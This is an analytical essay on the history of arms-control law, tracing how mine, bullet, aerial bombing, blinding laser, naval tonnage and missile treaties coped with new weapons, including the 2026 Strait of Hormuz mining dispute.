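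This gap in wording probably doesn't explain much of the harm mines have done since 1945. In 1988 an Iranian contact mine worth about $1,500 nearly sank the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* and did some $96 million of damage, according to Truver. A moored contact mine also damaged the USS *Tripoli* off Kuwait in 1991. Forces loyal to the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi moored mines off Misrata in 2011, and one drifted free, which is the danger the drafters of Article 1 had in mind. *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (Pedrozo 2024) notes reports that navies have found more than 100 mines floating in the Black Sea since 2022. Newer types have also done damage. Libya laid bottom mines in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Suez in 1984, and as many as 23 ships reported underwater explosions, though Truver thinks four of those reports were probably insurance fraud. But a treaty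 covering every kind of mine would have made little difference in the other cases, because the existing treaty already covered the mines used and the states concerned were not bound by it or did not observe it.

### From treaty to custom

The rules nevertheless also became *customary law*, which no participation clause can suspend. Customary law arises when states follow a practice because they regard it as legally required.

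The *San Remo Manual* of 1994 is the best-known statement of these rules. Naval officers and lawyers wrote it in a private capacity, so it binds nobody by itself, but many navies draw on it. Letts lists four principles that the manual derives from Hague VIII and custom. A belligerent may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose. It must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe if it loses control. It must give notice of minefields and record where they are so that someone can clear them. All four principles apply to acoustic mines as easily as to contact mines, because they concern what the minelayer does rather than how the mine fires.

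The International Court of Justice's first case arose after mines damaged two British warships off Albania in 1946. In 1949 the court held that Albania should have warned shipping. It based this duty on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity", rather than on Hague VIII, which applies only in wartime.

Nicaragua's case against the United States went further. According to the court's findings, reprinted in the ICRC's *Nicaragua v. United States of America* (1986), the American president authorised a government agency in late 1983 or early 1984 to mine Nicaraguan ports, and mines appeared in or near El Bluff, Corinto and other harbours soon afterwards. Nobody issued a warning. The International Court of Justice ruled by fourteen votes to one that failing to disclose the mines breached customary law. The judges reasoned that Hague VIII requires belligerents to take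 precautions and notify danger zones even in war, so a state could hardly owe less in peacetime. The ruling refers simply to "the mines" and does not depend on how they were set off.

The extent of the custom is less certain. Courts and manuals clearly support the duty to warn, but the more technical rules have a thinner basis because states have laid mines only occasionally since 1945. *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law* counts 24 mining events in that period, and in several of the best known the minelayer ignored the rules. Truver remarks that states may have broken the rules more often than they followed them. Custom can survive violations if other states condemn them as violations, as NATO officers did at Misrata, but two dozen incidents are little evidence that custom requires an influence mine to become harmless after an hour adrift.

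### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The newest test of the rules began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. In mid-March, American intelligence claimed that Iran had begun to mine the strait, according to The Indian Express' *How Iran's use of naval mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The American military said it had destroyed 16 minelayers but gave no information about mines already in the water.

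On 23 March, CBS News reported that American intelligence had detected at least a dozen Maham 3 and Maham 7 mines. The Maritime Executive's *Two Types of Iranian Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) repeats that report, but adds that President Trump had earlier said there were "no reports" of mining. Another American official put the number below a dozen, according to Zee News' *Iran's 1987-style mine tactic* (2026). All these figures come from one side in the war, mostly through unnamed officials.

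Both types are influence mines. Sutton (2026), in *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines*, describes the Maham-3 as a moored mine with a 120-kilogram charge that works in water up to 100 metres deep. Acoustic sensors trigger it, and it can also carry a magnetic fuse. The Maham-7 sits on the seabed and, according to Zee News, uses acoustic and magnetic sensors. Iran also has the Maham-1, a contact mine with horns, but the March reports of what was in the strait do not mention it.

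Accounts conflict on whether mines have hit any ships. *Iran's Hormuz trap* (Hilotin, 2026) reported in March that no mine strike on a ship had been confirmed, and that traffic had nearly stopped mainly because of drone and unmanned boat attacks. By early September the United States said it had cleared the main shipping lanes, though *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported a new worry about mines that Iran could launch by rocket. In late October Iran blamed sea mines for damage to a tanker, but *Why Iran pushes 'sea mines' narrative* (Hilotin, 2026) pointed to limpet mines, which are attached to a hull by hand. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that by 21 November Iran's Revolutionary Guards were announcing mine strikes daily, and that naval experts doubted these claims.

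Hague VIII does not apply to this war as a treaty. Under Article 7, it applies only if all the belligerents are parties. The United States ratified it in 1909, but Iran signed in 1907 and never ratified, and Verdragenbank does not list Israel. Article 7 would therefore exclude the war even if the reported mines were contact mines, which on the strict reading they are not.

Legal commentators have mostly passed over these obstacles. In Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* (2026), the experts describe the convention's provisions as customary law that binds every state, and do not discuss whether it covers influence mines. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, published in April, applies the convention's duties directly to Iran without mentioning that Iran never ratified it. This skips a step in the argument, but does not weaken the case for the duty to warn, which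 the Nicaragua judgment supports independently. The commentators' most serious charge rests on the law of the sea, not Hague VIII. Neutral ships have a right to pass through international straits even in wartime, and a state may not use mines to deny it.

The facts needed to judge Iran's conduct are also in dispute. *Mined and Blockaded* relies on reports that crews in small boats laid the mines in the dark without recording their positions, and that some mines had since drifted. If so, Iran failed to keep the records that custom requires and could not have given an accurate warning or cleared the mines afterwards. But according to the open-source assessments that Hilotin cited in March, the mines were in fixed positions that Iran probably knew. In that case, Iran could have published the positions and chose not to. It issued only general warnings that ships might hit mines, and directed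 traffic into corridors it controlled.

A state in that position gains more from the fear of mines than from the few ships they might sink, so it has a reason to hide where they are or to claim it has laid more than it has. The 1907 drafters allowed some concealment by letting a belligerent delay its notice for military reasons. Adding influence mines to the treaty would not remove the incentive to hide mines or exaggerate their number.

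## Have bans written before a weapon was used ever worked?

States have agreed on very few pre-emptive bans, and the three best-known had different results. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets has mostly held, although the British army later adopted another bullet that caused similar wounds. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons had expired before anyone dropped a bomb from an aeroplane. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers seems to have held, but armies may not have wanted the weapon much.

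### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded on contact with hard surfaces, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on contact with soft ones, so it would go off inside a human body. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed an international ban.

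The declaration opens by arguing that a state may legitimately try only to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough for that. Weapons that needlessly worsen the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond this purpose. The parties therefore gave up, in the words of the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that is explosive or carries "fulminating or inflammable substances". The weight limit separated bullets from artillery shells, which every army meant to keep.

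The drafters expected weapons to change. They reserved the right to reach a new understanding about "future improvements which science may effect" whenever someone drew up a precise proposal. But they set no date for a review, and no party had to propose anything.

The change came about thirty years later and was partly a return to an older kind of bullet. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European army commanders, notes that before the mid-nineteenth century soldiers fired soft lead bullets, which tended to expand on impact. The British army's new rifle of the 1890s made small wounds that rarely killed at once, so a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded as it entered the body. The 1868 declaration did not cover this bullet because it contained no explosive. The British government said so when the question came up in Parliament in 1898, but found it harder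 to answer the charge that it was ignoring the declaration's spirit.

This is a clear case of lag, and the 1899 Hague conference responded with another rule. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, defended the bullet by claiming that a wounded soldier in a "civilized" war would stop fighting, whereas a "savage" would keep advancing. The other delegations were not persuaded, and some found the ban easier to support because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* translates the declaration as a ban on "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". The declaration gives two examples, bullets whose jacket leaves part of the core bare and bullets with incisions. Because the ban covers the effect and these are only examples, a manufacturer cannot escape it by making bullets expand in some other way.

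Britain accepted the new declaration in 1907, about ten years after production of the bullet began. It did so largely to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet. Both rules gave little protection to the people British troops shot with it in colonial campaigns, because they applied only to wars between the parties, a limit Britain had insisted on in 1868.

The 400-gramme limit also became outdated. During the First World War, airmen wanted incendiary and explosive rounds against balloons and aircraft, and these could weigh far less than 400 grammes. Draft rules on air warfare from 1923 declared such rounds lawful when fired by or at aircraft, even for parties to the 1868 declaration. States have mostly kept the central ban, on exploding bullets used against people. The American military still has lawyers review each new bullet, partly for whether it causes unnecessary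 suffering, an idea that goes back to the declaration's preamble.

### Bombing from the air

The delegates of 1899 objected to bombing from balloons because it was inaccurate. They expected a steerable and more accurate balloon before long, so they limited the ban to five years. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn wrote in 1910 that states had accepted the ban largely because nobody had made much progress with attacks from the air.

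According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the ban on bombing from the air took effect on 4 September 1900 and expired for every party exactly five years later. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia were parties, but Britain was not. The ban therefore applied to both sides for nearly the whole of the Russo-Japanese War, but bombing from the air was hardly practical yet, so their compliance is weak evidence that the ban worked.

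When the second Hague conference considered renewing the ban in 1907, the main powers had changed sides. France, Germany and Italy now opposed it, according to Kuhn because each had made progress in aeronautics. Britain, which had earlier refused the ban, now supported it because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. States that expect a weapon to be valuable can evidently support or oppose a ban on it, depending on which states they expect to have it.

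In the official British translation, the FCDO's *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), the renewed declaration was to last "to the close of the Third Peace Conference". That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935, according to the party list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Italy had never joined, and it invaded Ethiopia two months later and bombed it heavily.

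An Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in Libya in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Both declarations covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", a description that fits an aeroplane well enough. The 1907 ban did not govern the attack because Italy had stayed out and the Ottoman government had signed without ratifying, so better wording would have made no difference.

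Some delegates in 1907 wanted a permanent ban but managed only to add the words "by whatever means" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, which left an attacker free to argue that a city was defended. In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, a private body of legal scholars, concluded that states could wage war from the air as long as civilians faced no greater danger than from war on land or at sea. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

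The Washington conference of 1922 then set up a commission of jurists, who completed the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. Article 22 forbade bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civil population", of destroying private property of no military character, or of injuring non-combatants. This ban did not depend on the type of aircraft, so new designs could not have made it obsolete. But the powers concerned never adopted the rules. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, Britain led another attempt to prohibit bombing, which also failed.

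The military lawyer William Boothby dates the first formal agreement on rules for attacking land targets from the air to the additional protocol of 1977. That was 78 years after the balloon declaration. In between, bombers destroyed Guernica and much of urban Germany and Japan, and dropped atomic bombs on two cities.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the question of blinding at an international Red Cross conference and asked it to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a few states interested in the weapons opposed the request, and most of the others thought it was science fiction. She was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, so she describes the campaign as an insider.

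The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. Opponents of a rule argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Many officials also found it hard to accept any limit on the harm one soldier may do to another in combat. The experts disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but most wanted a new protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's drafters had put general provisions in the main text and rules on particular weapons in separate protocols, so that states could add rules for future weapons without reopening the whole treaty.

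The campaign's opportunity came at the convention's first review conference, which governments had called to tighten the rules on landmines. Lasers got onto the agenda only because Sweden kept pressing for their inclusion. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, because it had few laser victims to show. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the American delegation opposed one. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said the problems a protocol would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

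That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the main uses. The American army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device that could blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign because ministries could no longer treat the problem as distant.

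In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and at the end of July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations. The government had approved a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes the day before, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). A small group of states settled the most disputed wording on 3 October, and the conference adopted the protocol ten days later.

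The ICRC had proposed a broader, purpose-based rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments refused to ban blinding unless the rule specified the weapon. Article 1 of the final text, the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995), instead keeps the key terms of Perry's announcement. It forbids parties to employ, or transfer to anyone, laser weapons that are "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, whether "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Each part of this definition leaves some weapons or uses lawful.

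| Wording | What it leaves lawful |
|---|---|
| "employ" and "transfer" | Developing, making and storing the weapons |
| "specifically designed" | Lasers built for another task, such as rangefinding, even if they can blind |
| "permanent blindness" | Lasers that dazzle temporarily |
| "unenhanced vision" | Lasers designed to harm only eyes behind binoculars or gunsights |

"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to acuity below 20/200 with both eyes. Article 2 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Legal Tools Database, 1995) says parties must take "all feasible precautions" against causing such blindness with other lasers, including by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding incidental to legitimate military use.

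The protocol improved in one respect on the gas declaration of 1899, whose phrase "sole object" let lawyers defend any gas shell that had a second purpose. A laser weapon falls under the protocol even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. But the test still depends on what the designer intended. The American army described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, although if a soldier was looking through a gunsight, the sight would concentrate the beam on the most sensitive part of his eye. Human Rights Watch warned before the conference that Perry's wording seemed chosen to protect every existing American laser programme.

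### Did the laser ban stop anything that states wanted?

The military case for these lasers was weak. Human Rights Watch reported estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding any. Its interviews with people in the American programmes suggested that blinding lasers would add little in a major war, where armies already had accurate long-range weapons. In smaller conflicts, the lasers' size, weight, cost and unreliability limited their use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also judged that they had limited military value.

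Some armies did want blinding lasers, however. Reports named eight countries that were researching laser weapons, Norinco was advertising one for sale, and the American army had a $275 million plan for about 2,500 LCMS units. It is unclear how much of this the negotiations stopped. The political scientist Jeffrey Morton wrote in 1998 that the Pentagon had cancelled its research programme shortly before the conference, but that is hard to reconcile with the contract of 31 August unless the cancellation came in the last few weeks. The ban probably ended some work on a marginal weapon. It exempted the lasers that armies relied on, and the American government would probably not have agreed to it otherwise.

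Blinding lasers may also have been used before they were banned. In *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported the ICRC's account of an American soldier in Kuwait blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker during the 1991 Gulf War. American military intelligence thought laser eye injuries highly probable in the Iran–Iraq War. The soldier in Kuwait was looking through a rangefinder, and the protocol's definition does not cover lasers designed only to attack eyes behind such devices.

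Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify the blinding laser protocol on 30 January 1998, bringing it into force six months later, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (1998). The protocol had 110 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. There seems to be no well-documented case of a party using a banned laser in war. But the protocol does not provide for inspections, and it does not prohibit armies from storing such weapons.

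Known incidents tend to fall outside the definition. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of using a laser that blinded some of its crew, though not permanently. China said it had used the device only to measure speed and distance.

The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* argues that states set a clear limit early enough to influence how laser weapons developed. That may be right, but armies would probably have shown the same restraint if they had concluded that blinding lasers were not worth buying. The blinding laser protocol shows that states can agree on a pre-emptive ban and keep it for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so for a weapon they expected to win wars.

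### Do failed early rules help later ones?

Researchers who study the timing of weapons law would judge an early rule both by its immediate effect on the weapon and by what later lawmakers built on it. Negotiators usually borrow existing wording and compare new weapons to ones that states have already condemned. These researchers add that states seldom go back to treating a weapon as unregulated once they have regulated it, so even a broken rule gives campaigners something to cite, as Price argued about the gas declaration.

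The best evidence that an early ban can help with a later one is the 1868 St Petersburg ban on exploding bullets, which did not cover the dum-dum but helped delegates in 1899 write a ban that did. When Britain objected to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the president of the commission answered that its language resembled what Britain had approved at St Petersburg. All three Hague declarations of 1899 cite the 1868 text in their preambles.

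The evidence on bombing is weaker. France justified its first large raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that they made poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 air rules when it condemned bombing in Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963, in a case about the 1945 atomic bombings. These examples suggest that governments and courts took the idea of limits seriously, but it did not prevent the French raid or the atomic bombings.

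The long time span also makes the argument hard to disprove. Within 78 years, some later agreement will probably follow almost any failed rule, and supporters can always say that a rule with no successor needs more time. Evidence that negotiators in 1977 relied on the earlier texts and would have agreed to less without them would make the argument more convincing. After the Second World War, they had many other reasons to protect civilians from bombing.

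To their credit, the researchers included an obvious failure among their three cases, but they did not compare those cases with weapons that had no early rule. Antipersonnel landmines are one example. Armies had used them for decades before most states banned them in 1997, so a later ban does not require an early one. Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, has presented a wider project on timing. According to a University of Oxford seminar notice, it draws on six historical cases and also covers rules that states made while a weapon was coming into use or after armies had used it widely. This should help show whether early rules do better than late ones, though the project still leaves out weapons that states never regulated.

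The balloon declaration is evidence against the claim that regulation is rarely undone. States let it expire in 1905, and most of the great powers declined to renew it. Early rules can also do harm, because lawyers can use a narrow ban to argue that a broader principle no longer covers the weapon, as the dispute over gas showed. The British government made a milder version of this argument when it defended the dum-dum bullet on the grounds that it was not explosive.

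The argument is persuasive for bullets, because the later rule came fairly soon and its drafters openly relied on the earlier one. It is plausible for bombing, but even if the early rules contributed to the law of 1977, they did not protect the people whom bombers killed before then.

### The case for waiting

The American lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work and that states should rely on the existing laws of war. Captain Mahan made a more general case for waiting in 1899, when he argued about gas shells that drafters who have not seen a weapon in use can only guess what to forbid.

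Waiting has its own difficulty, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become hard. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay published by the ICRC (2019), Renic applies this dilemma to autonomous weapons and suggests acting at the moment of "viability", when people expect a battle-ready weapon soon but armies do not yet depend on it.

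The laser campaign fits this advice. It failed in 1986, when officials thought the weapon was science fiction, and succeeded in the year one appeared at an arms fair. Bombing from the air is a counterexample. States accepted a ban in 1899, when useful air attacks were still a prospect, but the leading air powers refused to renew it in 1907, when such attacks were becoming practical. The outcomes probably differed because governments expected much more from aircraft than from blinding lasers. If a weapon looks valuable, the leading states may decide to keep it once it is nearly usable, so campaigners who wait until it is viable may miss the only time those states would have agreed to a ban.

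Such an early agreement may not be worth much, since the states that accepted the balloon ban dropped it as soon as it would have meant giving up something useful. Under a longer term, they would at least have had to denounce the ban openly, with a year's notice, instead of letting it expire.

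## What happened when treaties limited size, number or range?

Between the world wars, and again during the Cold War, governments agreed to limit weapons they had no intention of giving up. They capped something measurable, such as the weight of a ship, the number of missile launchers or the distance a missile could fly. States mostly kept to these limits while they were in force, unlike the Hague rules on gas and mines. But they also put money and design effort into whatever the limits didn't cover.

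### Why negotiators choose numbers

Numbers are easy to bargain over. Governments that would never agree on whether battleships are legitimate can still agree to allow one navy five tons for every three of another's. A cap also lets a state give up part of a force instead of all of it, and it avoids the kind of argument about intentions that the phrase "sole object" caused.

The main attraction of limits on size, number or range is that the other side can check them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI systems offer nothing comparable. In their example, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads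 gave off.

The things inspectors can count are usually proxies for what governments fear, as missiles were for warheads. Battleship tonnage was a fairly good proxy for naval power when the negotiators chose it.

### Battleships and cruisers

When the Washington naval conference opened in November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large battleships that they could hardly afford. Scharre and Lamberth think a primary motive for signing was to avoid a costly arms race. The treaty, whose text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could carry a gun larger than 16 inches in calibre. Navies had to disable most of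 their surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

For warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers, the parties limited each vessel to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could build. The American government had wanted to limit the totals for these ships too. France refused a low limit on submarines, and Britain then refused any limit on the smaller ships that hunted them.

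Most cruisers of the time were well below 10,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers as close to the limit as they could, because a smaller ship would have been at a disadvantage against a rival's largest. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers because Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer but larger ones.

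The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States eighteen cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. Britain and Japan had already built or started that many, so the cap came after most of the race it was meant to prevent. The three countries also agreed to limit the total tonnage of their smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits.

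The London treaty also closed a gap in the rule on aircraft carriers. The Washington definition covered only carriers of more than 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun the *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 tons, which would not have counted towards Japan's total. The London definition covered carriers of any size. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as published by NavWeaps, also bars carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting guns above 6.1 inches, presumably to prevent navies from building cruisers and calling them carriers.

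But the new rule sorted cruisers by the calibre of their guns, so designers turned to large cruisers with many small guns. Japan began the *Mogami* class in 1931, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each ship. The American navy responded with a class that carried fifteen 6-inch guns, and Britain also built bigger light cruisers than it had wanted. Japan had designed its ships so that they could take 8-inch guns later, and it fitted them once the treaties had ended.

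Some navies also cheated. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a thousand tons or more, and the *Mogami* was far heavier than the 8,500 tons Japan declared. The treaties measured "standard displacement", a ship's weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Foreign observers could count ships in a harbour, but no government had the right to weigh another's ships. Navies therefore kept to the limits on number much better than those on weight.

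The cruiser race was not really a case of lag, because cruisers had not changed in a way the drafters failed to foresee, and the American delegation had tried to limit them. Aircraft carriers are closer to lag. The drafters treated existing carriers as "experimental" and let navies replace them at any age, a sensible allowance for a new technology. They also let each party convert two capital-ship hulls, otherwise due for scrapping, into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A U.S. Navy history says this encouraged navies to convert hulls, perhaps unintentionally. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* began as battleships or battlecruisers, and all four fought in the Pacific war, where carriers mattered more than battleships. The parties had capped the carriers' tonnage but not the aircraft, whose range and striking power improved greatly between 1922 and 1941.

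### Japan's exit

The Japanese navy had long resented being limited to three-fifths of the American or British total. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second conference in London after failing to win parity. Both treaties lapsed at the end of that year. Japan withdrew lawfully, for political and strategic reasons that better definitions would not have removed.

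Britain, France and the United States tried to continue the limits without Japan. Their 1936 treaty (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, provided the other Washington parties joined. Japan did not join, so the gun limit went back to 16 inches. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, the three governments raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. A treaty that allows its limits to rise is less brittle than one with fixed limits, but the remaining members can only react to what the state that left is doing.

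The Washington limits still saved a great deal of money. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides from a publisher of naval wargames, puts the capital ships due for scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons. That seems plausible, since the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing to scrap nearly 1.9 million tons. For about fourteen years the five navies built hardly any new battleships. They spent some of the savings on cruisers, but a cruiser cost much less than a battleship.

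### Germany's "pocket battleships"

The Treaty of Versailles let Germany keep six old battleships and replace each of them after twenty years with a ship of no more than 10,000 tons. A normal battleship of the period weighed two or three times as much, so the Allies expected the replacements to be slow ships suited to coastal defence.

The German navy began building the *Deutschland* in 1929. Its designers saved weight by welding much of the hull instead of riveting it, and gave it diesel engines for a very long range. It carried six 11-inch guns, enough to outgun any cruiser built under the Washington rules, and was faster than almost every battleship. The British press called it a pocket battleship. Guns that size would have made it a capital ship under the Washington treaty, counted against its owner's total, but Germany was not a party.

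The *Deutschland* is the clearest case of a naval limit falling behind technology. The Allies had relied on a weight limit to keep German ships weak, but engineers learned to get more fighting power out of each ton. The design also depended partly on cheating, since the *Deutschland* exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by several hundred tons and its two sister ships exceeded it by more.

Germany offered to give up its *Deutschland* class of warships in return for a place in the Washington system of naval limits, but France opposed this. France then built the *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons, largely in response to the German ships. In 1935 Britain set the Versailles limits aside by agreeing that Germany could build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of its own. Those limits had kept the German navy small for some fifteen years, although Germany had accepted them only because it had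 lost the war.

### SALT I and multiple warheads

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was adding a couple of hundred long-range missiles a year. In May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), it and the United States signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds a missile, and satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. The freeze left the United States with about 1,700 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 2,350.

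The agreement did not limit warheads. When each missile carried one warhead, the number of launchers was also the number of targets a missile force could hit. That was changing, because the American military had begun to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, in 1970. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads in space and aims each at a different target, but its silo looks the same from above as one holding a single-warhead missile.

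By the mid-1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, and 31 submarines that each carried sixteen Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads apiece. These 1,046 launchers carried 1,650 warheads on land and nearly 5,000 at sea. Common estimates put all American strategic warheads, including those on bombers, at about 5,700 in 1972 and above 9,000 by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973, and its total rose from about 2,500 to perhaps 6,000 by 1980. The exact figures depend on how analysts count bombers, but both countries' totals clearly rose.

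SALT I left MIRVs unrestricted mostly by choice, though new technology made that choice far more harmful than it would have been ten years earlier. The negotiators knew about MIRVs and had discussed banning them in 1970. The American proposal required on-site inspection, which the Soviet government would not accept. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up while the United States could not build more. Neither side tried very hard to reach a ban, since the American military wanted to keep its lead and the Soviet military wanted to match it. Henry Kissinger, who had led the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

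A smaller dispute concerned missile size. The agreement barred either side from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation issued its own definition, which the Soviet delegation declined to accept. The Soviet military then replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried six warheads. American critics called this a violation, but the SS-19 was heavy only under the American definition.

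SALT I stopped the growth in launchers, and both governments continued to observe it after it expired in 1977. Later negotiators came closer to limiting warheads themselves. Under SALT II, signed in 1979, every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs counted as carrying them, but the American Senate never ratified the treaty. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, capped warheads nearly twenty years after the SALT I freeze. It depended on inspections that no Soviet government would have accepted in 1972.

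### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Each side could have two sites with 100 interceptors each, a limit reduced to one site in 1974. The negotiators thought a strong defence on one side would push the other to build more missiles to overwhelm it.

The two governments also planned for technology that did not exist yet. Interceptors at the time were rockets guided by radar, but lasers might one day do the same job. Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, covered future systems "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such a system, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it and adopt them as amendments.

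The clause caused little trouble until the Reagan administration wanted to develop lasers and other weapons to shoot down missiles from space. Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems, but in October 1985 the administration announced that this ban did not apply to systems using new physical principles. Its lawyers argued that the treaty defined an ABM system by its 1972 components, so lasers fell only under Agreed Statement D, which required just discussion before deployment. They added that the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement if the treaty already covered every future technology.

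Defenders of the traditional reading had a good answer. The treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which suggests that the list was illustrative, so Article V covered lasers in space. Agreed Statement D was still needed, because the treaty allowed each side to develop and test defences at fixed sites on land, and without the statement a party might have deployed a laser there. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, held this view, and Senator Sam Nunn reached the same conclusion after studying the negotiating record in 1987. Congress refused to pay for tests that depended on the broader reading, and the Clinton administration formally dropped that reading in 1993.

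The traditional reading seems much stronger. But the episode shows that a clause written to keep a treaty up to date can give lawyers a new argument for escaping it. Agreed Statement D also committed the two governments only to negotiate about a new technology, and either could have refused to agree.

The Soviet Union plainly breached the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside its territory, where the treaty did not allow one. It admitted the violation in 1989.

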